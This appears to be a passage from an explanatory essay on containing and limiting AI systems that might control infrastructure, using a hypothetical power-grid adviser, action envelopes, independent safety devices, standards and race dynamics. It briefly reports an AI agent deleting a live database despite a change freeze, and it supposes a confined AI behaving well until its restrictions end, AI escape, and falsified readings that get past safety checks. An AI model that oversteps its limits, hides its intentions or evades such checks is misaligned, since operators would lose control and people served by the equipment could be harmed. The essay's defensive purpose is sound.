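During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and chose to fire. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

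The crew in the Tornado case had a minute to decide whether to fire, but few ways to check the information from the Patriot system. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they had little access to the wider picture of the airspace. A US Defense Science Board task force later described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

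Extra time would have helped the Patriot crew only if it had let them consult someone else. If the target had been a real missile, the delay could have been fatal. The Army wanted automatic modes because a crew that reacts slowly may be the first to die, a more serious risk than the blackout that a slow grid operator usually faces.

### Trading

In automated trading, fixed rules can do damage quickly, and people can take a long time to stop them. On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the US stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target rate was 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to the joint report by the US market regulators, other automated traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. The extra volume made the program sell faster. The price fell by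 about 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

An automatic stop then did more than any human reviewer could have. The exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, far too little time for a committee to meet but enough for some buyers to return, and afterwards the price began to recover.

Two years later, staff at the trading firm Knight Capital had 45 minutes to respond to a software fault and still handled it badly. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, so it ran an old, faulty program. While handling 212 customer orders, the program made more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, and the firm lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's staff had made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly.

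Knight's staff were on the loop and had plenty of time to press a button, but they had no quick way to tell what was wrong and no procedure for stopping everything before diagnosing the fault. At roughly $10 million a minute, a nine-minute review like the grid company's would have cost about $90 million. Supervision therefore needs its own time budget, one that accounts for the harm done while people diagnose the fault.

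### The legal line in medicine

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, professionals must be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that they are not meant to rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in guidance finalised in 2022 that software for time-critical decisions falls outside the exemption. A doctor alerted that a patient may be developing sepsis, for example, is unlikely to have time to work through the reasons for the alert. The FDA also cited automation bias, which it expected to be stronger when people have to act quickly. It revised the guidance in January 2026, but the statute still makes the exemption depend on independent review.

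Software that loses the exemption can still be sold, but its maker has to meet the FDA's rules for medical devices, which can mean first showing that it is safe and effective. The FDA draws the line at whether a clinician can realistically judge the advice, which seems sensible. A sepsis alert is only words on a screen, and a clinician still decides what to do, but if the clinician can't judge the alert, the evidence for it has to come from testing the software.

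European law on infrastructure is less strict. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the EU's AI Act does not prohibit fully automatic operation of high-risk systems, but requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them. People can do this without approving each action.

### When a system stops being text-only

Once the adviser's output controls the breakers directly, the adviser is an agent and no longer text-only, even if it runs on small hardware. Capping its computing power and memory doesn't reduce the number of homes that depend on each breaker.

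The company could keep an operator in the room and end up in nearly the same position. For example, it could add a screen that shows each plan for ten seconds with buttons marked "approve" and "decline". If a plan goes ahead when the operator does nothing, the operator is on the loop, whatever the company calls the job. If the plan lapses instead, the operator is formally in the loop but can't complete a five-minute check in ten seconds, and will probably approve rather than let the line fail.

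Approval protects the grid only to the extent that operators approve good plans more often than bad ones, which the planted slips described earlier can measure. With five minutes for each slip, operators might approve 98 percent of good plans and 10 percent of bad ones. With ten seconds, they might approve 97 and 95 percent. If a company's AI system produced 365 harmful answers a year, the number getting through would rise from about 36 to about 347, compared with all 365 with no review.

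When equipment has to act too quickly for a person to review each action, people can still review its fixed rules in advance. Engineers can spend months checking the settings of a relay that will have to act in 42 milliseconds, and they can also examine the rules of TCAS and the ground-collision system beforehand. They can't do the same for the plans of an AI model that works out a new one for each emergency, because the plan doesn't exist until the emergency begins. The need for speed is therefore a good argument for automatic equipment, but a much weaker one for connecting the adviser to it.

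## Limits on what an automatic system may do

An action envelope is a set of actions and bounds that people approve in advance, within which a machine may act without asking. People can use one to limit which actions an AI model may take in an emergency, whatever plan it comes up with.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes such envelopes for software security, where a program may have to cut off an attacker before anyone can approve the step. They work like this:

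- An accountable person lists the actions that the machine may take.
- The same person sets bounds on those actions.
- People must be able to reverse each action within a time that the organisation can tolerate.
- People audit a sample of the actions afterwards.

An automatic system may take only certain actions without approval, and only people may change which actions those are. Any other action has to wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the system may not take it.

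Ghanem judges actions by how much harm a mistake would do, whether people could undo it, how much time there is for review, whether something independent of the AI can check the result, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. Reversibility matters most. On a power grid, an automatic system could be allowed to change a battery's output, because an operator can reverse the change and a meter shows what happened, but not to close a breaker, which might kill a repair crew. Ghanem accepts that physical systems need separate treatment, since people often can't undo what happens in them.

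Auditing a sample of actions takes much less work than approving every one. If the grid adviser sent a battery one command a minute, reviewing all 1,440 a day for five minutes each would take 120 hours, while checking 48 of them would take four hours. If one command in a hundred were bad, and the auditors recognised every bad one they saw, they would have a 38 percent chance of finding at least one in a day and a 97 percent chance in a week. Audits are therefore likely to find frequent mistakes but often miss rare ones, and they come too late to prevent either. Ghanem predicts that when there are very many actions, auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving each one, but this is still a hypothesis.

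### The safe-action catalogue

A list of permitted actions has to be precise. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a safe-action catalogue for operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment at industrial sites. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is well defined, whereas "Block suspicious traffic" doesn't specify which traffic, for how long or with whose approval.

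Suppose the grid company connects its adviser to a single battery that stores 40 megawatt-hours (MWh). This makes the adviser an agent, but one with a single permitted action. Its catalogue entry, with the envelope's bounds added, might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Battery |
|---|---|
| Equipment affected | One battery at one substation |
| Benefit | Relieves nearby lines |
| Side effect | Leaves less energy for later |
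| Bounds | Output changes by at most 2 MW a minute, and stays within 20 MW either way |
| Approval | None within the bounds |
| Maximum duration | 30 minutes, including the return to zero |
| How to reverse it | Bring the output back to zero at 2 MW a minute |
| Record for the audit | Time, readings, command, safety checks and result |

Ghanem would have a new system only give advice at first, while operators record which recommendations they accept. Automation would then begin with passive, reversible actions such as extra logging. Moving a battery is reversible but not passive, so it would be automated later, if at all.

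### What the battery could do within its bounds

With these bounds, the company can calculate the worst case without knowing the adviser's goals. If an operator needs five minutes to notice a bad change and stop it, the battery's output can change by at most 2 × 5 = 10 MW in that time. If nobody intervened, the battery could go from charging at 20 MW to supplying 20 MW, but this 40 MW change would take 20 minutes.

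The rate limit slows the adviser down, which gives people time to react but also limits how much it can help. The Iberian grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first transformer disconnected, and in that time this battery could change its output by only 0.9 MW. Limits this tight are useful for problems that develop over several minutes. Faster problems need either equipment that follows fixed rules, such as relays, or limits tested well enough to show that even the worst permitted action would be tolerable.

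The worst case also grows with the number of units. Six identical advisers with a battery each could change the total by 60 MW in five minutes. The company can't count on their mistakes cancelling out, because copies with the same weights and similar readings would probably make the same mistake at the same time. If the local grid can absorb a sudden change of only 10 MW, the company has to limit each battery to a third of a megawatt a minute.

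Alternatively, one device could limit the combined output. A single battery could then change its output faster when the others were steady, but the limit would depend on communication between the sites. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a design without a central limiter. Each agent has its own safeguard, and the safety of the whole depends on how the safeguards interact, so somebody still has to show that the local limits are safe together.

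Even with one battery, actions that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Within its 30 minutes, the adviser could raise the battery's output to 20 MW over ten minutes, hold it there for ten and lower it over the last ten. That uses about 6.7 MWh. Six such runs in a row would empty the battery in three hours, perhaps just before the evening peak, without breaking any rule in the catalogue.

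The company could prevent this with a limit that covers all the runs together, such as always keeping at least 10 MWh in the battery. It could also limit how often the output may change direction, in case repeated swings disturb the grid. Engineers may not think of every harmful combination, but a catalogue with few actions gives them fewer combinations to consider.

### A safety device outside the AI

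Telling the adviser to respect these limits does little to enforce them. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial of an AI coding platform in which an agent deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The vendor responded by changing the platform itself, for example by separating development from live data.

An independent safety function is a simple device or program outside the AI that blocks forbidden states whatever the AI sends. The battery could have a small controller with fixed rules and its own meter. The controller would carry out any command within the limits and otherwise do something safe, such as holding the output steady. The link from the adviser could be limited to whole numbers from −20 to 20, so engineers could test the controller's response to all 41 possible commands at many battery levels.

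In the Simplex architecture, a complicated controller runs the equipment, and a simpler, trusted one takes over when a monitor detects danger. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit an AI controller's authority without having to verify the AI itself.

The device has to allow for the time equipment takes to respond. Suppose the battery must never fall below 10 MWh, and its output can be lowered by only 2 MW a minute without disturbing the grid. Reducing the output from 20 MW to zero takes ten minutes and uses another 1.7 MWh, so the device has to step in when the battery is down to 11.7 MWh. At an output of *P* megawatts, it has to step in at 10 + *P*²/240 MWh.

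The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged reprint of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, says that a limit based only on inputs and outputs is usually unsuitable for equipment that responds slowly. It also warns that limits can be so tight that the AI does only what the limiter would have done anyway, leaving no reason to have the AI.

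Forbidden states are harder to recognise when the AI switches power lines, because switching one can overload another many miles away. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a program that simulates each proposed action and permits it only if every line would stay within its limit. Otherwise the program picks, from a small set of safer actions, the one that requires the fewest changes to the original proposal. This permits more useful actions than a fixed limit, but it depends on an accurate simulation. Ghanem recommends that the safety check be simpler and more cautious than the system it checks, and the battery's controller meets that standard more easily.

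### What the standards and official guidance ask for

ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers guidance rather than requirements. Its main design suggestions are a backup that doesn't use AI, a supervisor that keeps the AI within a "safe envelope", and several different AI components whose outputs are compared.

The report also classifies AI by its role in safety and by how well existing methods can show that it is safe. For the class that is hardest to show safe, according to the report, there are no known adequate methods if the AI performs a safety function or can affect one indirectly. If the AI is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function, engineers can use the established methods for ordinary equipment. The grid company should therefore prevent the adviser from changing the battery controller's settings or meter readings. The separation may still be incomplete if the adviser keeps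 sending forbidden commands, because these can make a safety system act more often, which the report counts as an indirect effect.

A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), sets two conditions for people or other systems to be able to take control of an AI system. The AI system must show its state to whoever controls it, and it must accept and carry out their instructions. The document treats uncertain states as unsafe and warns that some side effects can't be reversed. It also says designers should consider the time and effort needed to hand over control. For the battery, the five-minute figure should therefore come from drills with real operators, since every extra minute adds 2 MW to the worst case.

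In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries advise infrastructure operators to limit active AI control "without a human in the loop". They warn that when an AI system controls equipment directly, problems can grow before operators notice them. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment. The guidance is voluntary and does not recommend banning automatic control.

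The agencies also prefer data to flow one way, with the control network pushing out the readings an AI system needs without giving that system a permanent way back in. A text-only adviser can work like this, but the battery can't because commands have to travel back to it. Even a link that carries only one number from −20 to 20 is a way in, though it is much safer than general network access.

CISA and its partners also advise companies to consider established technology before choosing AI, and to make sure equipment can return to ordinary automation or manual control. The company might therefore let a conventional controller run the battery and ask the adviser only for a daily schedule, which an operator would have time to review.

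### From advice to commands at CERN

In *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025) combine pre-approved actions with human approval. ALICE is an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The experiment's FIT detector signals when particles have collided. ALICE can't collect data without it, so operators have to diagnose faults quickly, using information scattered across several tools.

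The assistant would gain abilities in two stages. In the pilot, it could only read measurements, alarm records and documents, and then give advice. Later, it could also propose a few "Quick Commands", such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards under conditions known to be safe. Experts would approve each command and its bounds in advance. Using one would take these steps:

1. The assistant proposes a command, explains why, and shows the exact operations that would follow.
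2. An operator with the right permissions confirms it.
3. Separate software checks the detector's current state and blocks the command if it finds a problem, such as a conflicting alarm.

The list of operations is a better basis for approval than the explanation, which could be persuasive but wrong. Ideally, the separate software would produce that list, so that a faulty assistant couldn't show reviewers one operation while requesting another.

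The isolation is weaker than an air gap. Mermer and colleagues propose a "logically isolated" network with no internet connection, but the assistant would also alert experts by text message and email, which requires some route out. Their paper is a proposal, so it has no results yet on how well operators would catch bad suggestions.

The grid company could do something similar with its eight checked switching plans. The adviser would propose one, an operator would confirm it, and separate software would block it if the records showed a crew on the line. This would shorten the review, because engineers would already have checked the plan and the operator would only need to decide whether it suited the situation.

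### When the limits or the device fail

A device can enforce a limit perfectly and still allow harm if people chose the wrong limit. A 10 MW change might be harmless while every nearby power line is working, but too much when one is out for repair. Ghanem argues that no automatic check can find such a mistake, because the check compares actions with the rules, and the rules themselves are wrong. The people responsible for the system have to find it.

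They can make this easier by tying the bounds to conditions. The battery's envelope could apply only while certain lines are in service, and expire after three months unless an engineer recalculates it. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that chains of failures in infrastructure can go beyond anything the designers assumed. In conditions that nobody has studied, the safest default is probably for the adviser to lose its permission and the battery to return to its conventional controller. That could mean losing the adviser's help in the worst emergencies, when people also have the least reason to trust it.

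The safety device can break down too. If it failed to block one forbidden command in 1,000, and the adviser sent ten forbidden commands a year, one would get through about every 100 years. As with two reviewers, a second device helps less if both can fail for the same reason. If one failure in twenty had a cause that affected both, such as a technician entering the same wrong setting on each, both would fail about once in 20,000 forbidden commands, or once every 2,000 years.

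These figures assume that forbidden commands are rare. An adviser that sent one every minute would get more than one a day past a single device, so the device should also disconnect the adviser after the first few. Technicians should regularly test the device with forbidden commands, because a device that rarely has to act could be broken for years without anyone noticing.

A faulty meter can make an otherwise working device fail. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) notes that safety checks of this kind are usually designed as if their readings showed the true state of the equipment, and that an attacker who falsifies several grid readings so that they agree with one another can get past the standard tests for bad data. Giving the device its own meter helps with accidental faults. For deliberate tampering, the paper proposes probing the grid to test whether it responds as the safety check's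 model predicts.

Using a second AI model as the safety device would bring back the problem of copies that make the same mistakes. Ghanem measures this by comparing the rate at which bad actions get past a checker with the rate expected if the two systems' errors were independent. For example, suppose one in 100 of the adviser's commands is bad, and the checker misses one in ten planted errors. If the errors were independent, one bad command would get through in every 1,000 commands. If the checker actually misses half of the adviser's own errors, five get through, five times as many.

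Ghanem cites experiments in which several AI-written versions of a program voted on each answer. In one, a vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining five versions gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors had been independent. A different model is therefore useful as an extra check, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the first, a problem that a fixed rule about megawatts doesn't have.

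## What containment costs and the pressure to loosen it

The battery's safety device is cheap because it has only one kind of command to check. Other forms of containment cost much more, and Babcock and colleagues sort them into three grades, partly by what developers would put up with:

| Grade | Standard | Examples | Who would probably accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Simple and convenient | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes | Most developers, including those who don't expect to build an AGI |
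| Medium | Costs stay within the same order of magnitude | Stopping the system from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs, outside supervision tested with drills, special hardware | Responsible developers who know their system may reach human level |
| Heavy | Strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing can get around it | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, encrypted computation, a data centre in a very inaccessible place | Few developers with competitors |

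Developers have to choose a grade of containment before they know exactly what their system can do. Light containment is partly for groups that don't have an AGI yet and want to keep one from escaping before they notice they have built it. If the system improves faster than they expect, they will still have the weakest protection when they need more.

How much of a burden a measure is also depends on the work. With an air gap, the grid company spends a minute or so loading a disc. The burden would be far greater at a company whose agents download software all day, which is the need OpenAI's package server met. Babcock and colleagues worry about containers that are usable only up to a point, after which a researcher breaks something critical to get around a limitation. Researchers may also switch off an alarm that seems to go off for no reason.

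Better engineering can make containment less burdensome. Babcock and colleagues class a measure as "medium" if it doesn't slow the system down but won't work with the software researchers prefer. Once someone fixes the incompatibility, the measure becomes "light."

### Computing under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on scrambled numbers without unscrambling them. As a toy example, suppose the grid company hides the numbers 12 and 30 by adding a secret 500 to each. The computer receives 512 and 530 and adds them to get 1,042. Someone who knows the secret subtracts 500 twice and gets 42, which the computer never had in readable form.

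If an AI system ran this way, anything that leaked from its machine would be unreadable without a key kept elsewhere. But real encryption schemes have to support multiplication too, and their scrambled numbers are much larger than the originals. On ordinary processors, computing with them commonly takes thousands of times longer, though the figure varies a lot with the model, the scheme and the hardware. A slip that took the adviser one minute would take almost 17 hours if the system ran 1,000 times slower, and about a week if it ran 10,000 times slower.

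Even then, the company would have to decrypt each slip before an operator could read it, so encryption would do nothing about bad or manipulative advice.

### What a slowdown does to a lead

Babcock and colleagues expect competition to rule out heavy containment, because anyone who used it would fall behind. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of a rival that uses no containment, and containment lets the developer work at a fraction *s* of the rival's speed. The rival catches up after 12/(1 − *s*) months, which is five years if *s* is 0.8, two years if it is 0.5, and about 13 months if it is 0.1. A developer with no lead falls behind immediately, even under medium containment.

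The grid company is under less pressure of this kind, since it isn't competing with anyone to build a better adviser. It would still save money if its adviser needed fewer people.

### Why text-only systems tend to become agents

A "tool AI" gives people information and leaves them to act on it, as a map program does when it suggests a route. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will usually replace tool AIs because agents are more useful and more intelligent.

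Agents are more useful partly because people are slow. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, speeding up the machine's part can never make the whole job more than 1/*h* times as fast. In the grid company's control room, people account for seven of the nine minutes between an overload and the end of the switching, so even an adviser that answered instantly would make the process only 9/7, or about 1.3, times as fast. Connecting the adviser to the breakers could save most of those seven minutes. As models get faster, people account for a larger share of the delay, so the temptation to remove them grows.

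Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. The example shows that a reviewer can eventually make results worse, but chess is an unusually favourable case for removing people. Its rules are complete and a lost game harms nobody, whereas an operator may know about a repair crew that isn't in the AI adviser's data.

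Customers also prefer to have the job done for them. Gwern points out that people who ask for directions want to be at their destination. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of advanced AI, likewise says that companies build AI agents because users want them.

Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn. Suppose a protective device trips at some unknown whole number of amps between 1 and 1,024. A system that can choose its own tests can find the number in ten tests by halving the range each time. A system that learns from random tests would typically need hundreds. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning from human games, but became superhuman only after playing against itself.

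But AlphaGo played those games inside a computer, which containment allows. Gwern also counts a model's choices about which parts of its input to focus on as "actions", and these need no outside connection either. His argument is much stronger for learning that requires real-world experiments. An adviser that could open breakers to see what happened would learn about the grid faster, but it might cut off a town's power.

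A text-only system could even recommend that it be given direct control. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool AI for the best plan that uses only the resources its controller has. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. If the grid company asked how to prevent overloads next summer, the adviser might honestly recommend letting it do the switching itself.

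### From chat models to agents, 2022 to 2026

The prediction has held up well so far. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only return text. Four years later the company's agents do part of its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much they help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how many tasks they completed without human help:

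| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate also depended on the kind of work, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, so the company evidently finds them worth paying for.

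A text-only model would complete none of these tasks unaided, because somebody would have to run its code. Suppose a company has 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in all. If agents complete 46 of them, they save 138 hours of work. Checking all 100 results for half an hour each takes 50 hours, so the company still saves 88 hours. But if each task involved 200 commands, and a person spent one minute approving each, the approvals alone would take 333 hours, which is longer than doing all the work by hand.

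Companies have a strong reason to stop approving each action an agent takes, because they can save labour and still review the results. But the agent may already have done harm by the time anyone reviews them.

Text-only systems, such as the document tool at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, may still have a future despite the shift to agents. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in places, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

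### Letting a system out on purpose

Much of the writing on containment assumes that developers want to keep the system in. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lists five reasons why people might choose to release it:

- They expect to make money, or fear losing to a competitor.
- They are criminals or terrorists.
- They believe for ethical or philosophical reasons that it should be free.
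- They are confident that it is safe.
- They are desperate, for example because they are close to death.

Any one of these pressures would be enough to loosen containment, so a defence against one does little about the rest. Requiring two signatures might stop an employee who thinks the adviser deserves its freedom, but not managers who have all agreed to connect it because a heatwave has left the control room short of staff.

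Confidence in the system is probably the most likely reason for a well-run company to loosen containment, but a good record supports that confidence less than people may think. Suppose the adviser prints fifty slips a day for two years, 36,500 in all, without a disaster. Even if the true rate were one disaster in about 12,000 slips, or about three every two years, a record that clean would have a 5 percent chance of occurring. The record also comes from a period when operators could refuse bad slips, and a system waiting for its restrictions to end might have behaved just as well.

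Sotala adds that a confined system may still be in control. His example is an AI that officially only advises a corporation but has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against its advice. The grid company could end up in the same position without changing any of its system's connections.

### The case for AI that doesn't act

The opposing view is that people can get most of what they want from AI without giving it much freedom to act. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the real danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. Developers could avoid that combination and still build very useful systems. For instance, AlphaGo is superhuman but narrow, and a general system can answer questions without acting by itself. He thinks scientists with good tools could make rapid progress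 in medicine without a data centre full of artificial scientists.

Aguirre admits that cures would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost". But he thinks waiting is much better than rushing, because people could still have the benefits later, whereas rushing might lose them everything. If the benefits would last 1,000 years, a ten-year delay gives up 1 percent of them, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. Somebody who is dying now would weigh the delay differently. About 60 million people die each year, so desperation, the last of Sotala's reasons, could be common.

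Aguirre's "Tool AI" is also a broader category than text-only AI. It includes narrow systems that act on their own, if they come with guarantees about what they can do. He wants each guarantee to consist of a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The battery with its fixed controller might qualify, so his argument supports limiting how far a system can act more than it supports banning action. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has supported a question-answering system without internet access, which is closer to the grid adviser.

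In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed to have no goals in the world. One part generates theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. To keep its forecasts from influencing events, the system can make them for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect, much like the counterfactual oracle.

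This design answers part of Gwern's argument about learning. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that isn't an agent can still use its probabilities to work out which experiment would be most informative. In the example of the protective device, the system could name each of the ten tests and leave a technician to carry them out. The company would learn just as much from each test, but would still have to pay the technician and wait for the results.

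A Scientist AI could also check what agents propose to do. Suppose an agent wants to close a breaker, and the Scientist AI estimates a 3 percent chance that this would injure someone. If the company's limit is 1 in 100,000, a program blocks the command. This could work at speeds too fast for human review. But the probability is then controlling equipment directly, and a badly wrong estimate could let a dangerous command through.

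Bengio and colleagues expect their Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution that more computation brings it closer to. If they are right, a tight resource cap would make this kind of system less safe, which is a good reason not to apply the same cap to every design. But the Scientist AI was a research plan in 2025, and the grid company can't assume that the model it downloads has no goals, so it would still want the locked cabinet.

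### Developers who don't hold back

Even if one developer contains its system well, others may not try to contain theirs. Suppose twenty developers each have an equally dangerous system, and each system has an independent 5 percent chance of escaping in a given year. The chance that at least one escapes that year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If one developer's containment were perfect, that would fall only to 62 percent. Cutting every developer's risk to 1 percent would lower it to 18 percent.

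This objection matters most for disasters that would affect everyone. The grid company still protects its customers from its own adviser by containing it, whatever anyone else does.

Common rules could change what is in each developer's interest. Suppose two rival developers earn these yearly profits, in billions of dollars:

| | Rival keeps tight containment | Rival loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps tight containment | 3 | 1 |
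| Developer loosens it | 4 | 2 |

The developer earns 1 billion more by loosening containment, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both loosen and earn 2 billion each, although each would have earned 3 billion if both had kept containment tight. An expected penalty of more than 1 billion for loosening would make tight containment the more profitable choice. If regulators caught only half the violations, the fine would have to exceed 2 billion.

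A developer in this position might sincerely ask for rules that it wouldn't follow alone. In September 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules. Rules would also require inspections, since outsiders can't easily tell how a company contains a system in its own data centre. Engineers are working on chips that could prove what software is running on them without revealing the model.

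If developers must pay for the damage their systems do, they have a financial reason to contain them carefully, and no one has to specify the right containment in advance. But a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters. A company worth $10 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage would pay at most 1 percent of the cost. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, because an insurer would want to inspect the containment before setting a price.

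A developer could also use its contained system to make containment less necessary. Babcock and colleagues see containment as a way to develop and test systems with more robust safety properties, not as a long-term solution. Those properties include learning what people value and helping developers find and fix the system's own bugs. One of the main uses that Bengio and colleagues foresee for their Scientist AI is finding safer ways to build more intelligent systems.

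Safety research can help even with developers who accept no rules, because they may adopt a good method if it adds little overhead. But the contained system might give bad advice about safety, so its developers should prefer results they can check. They should also ask for methods with low overhead, because competing developers would be no more likely to adopt a method that slowed every model a thousandfold than to adopt heavy containment.
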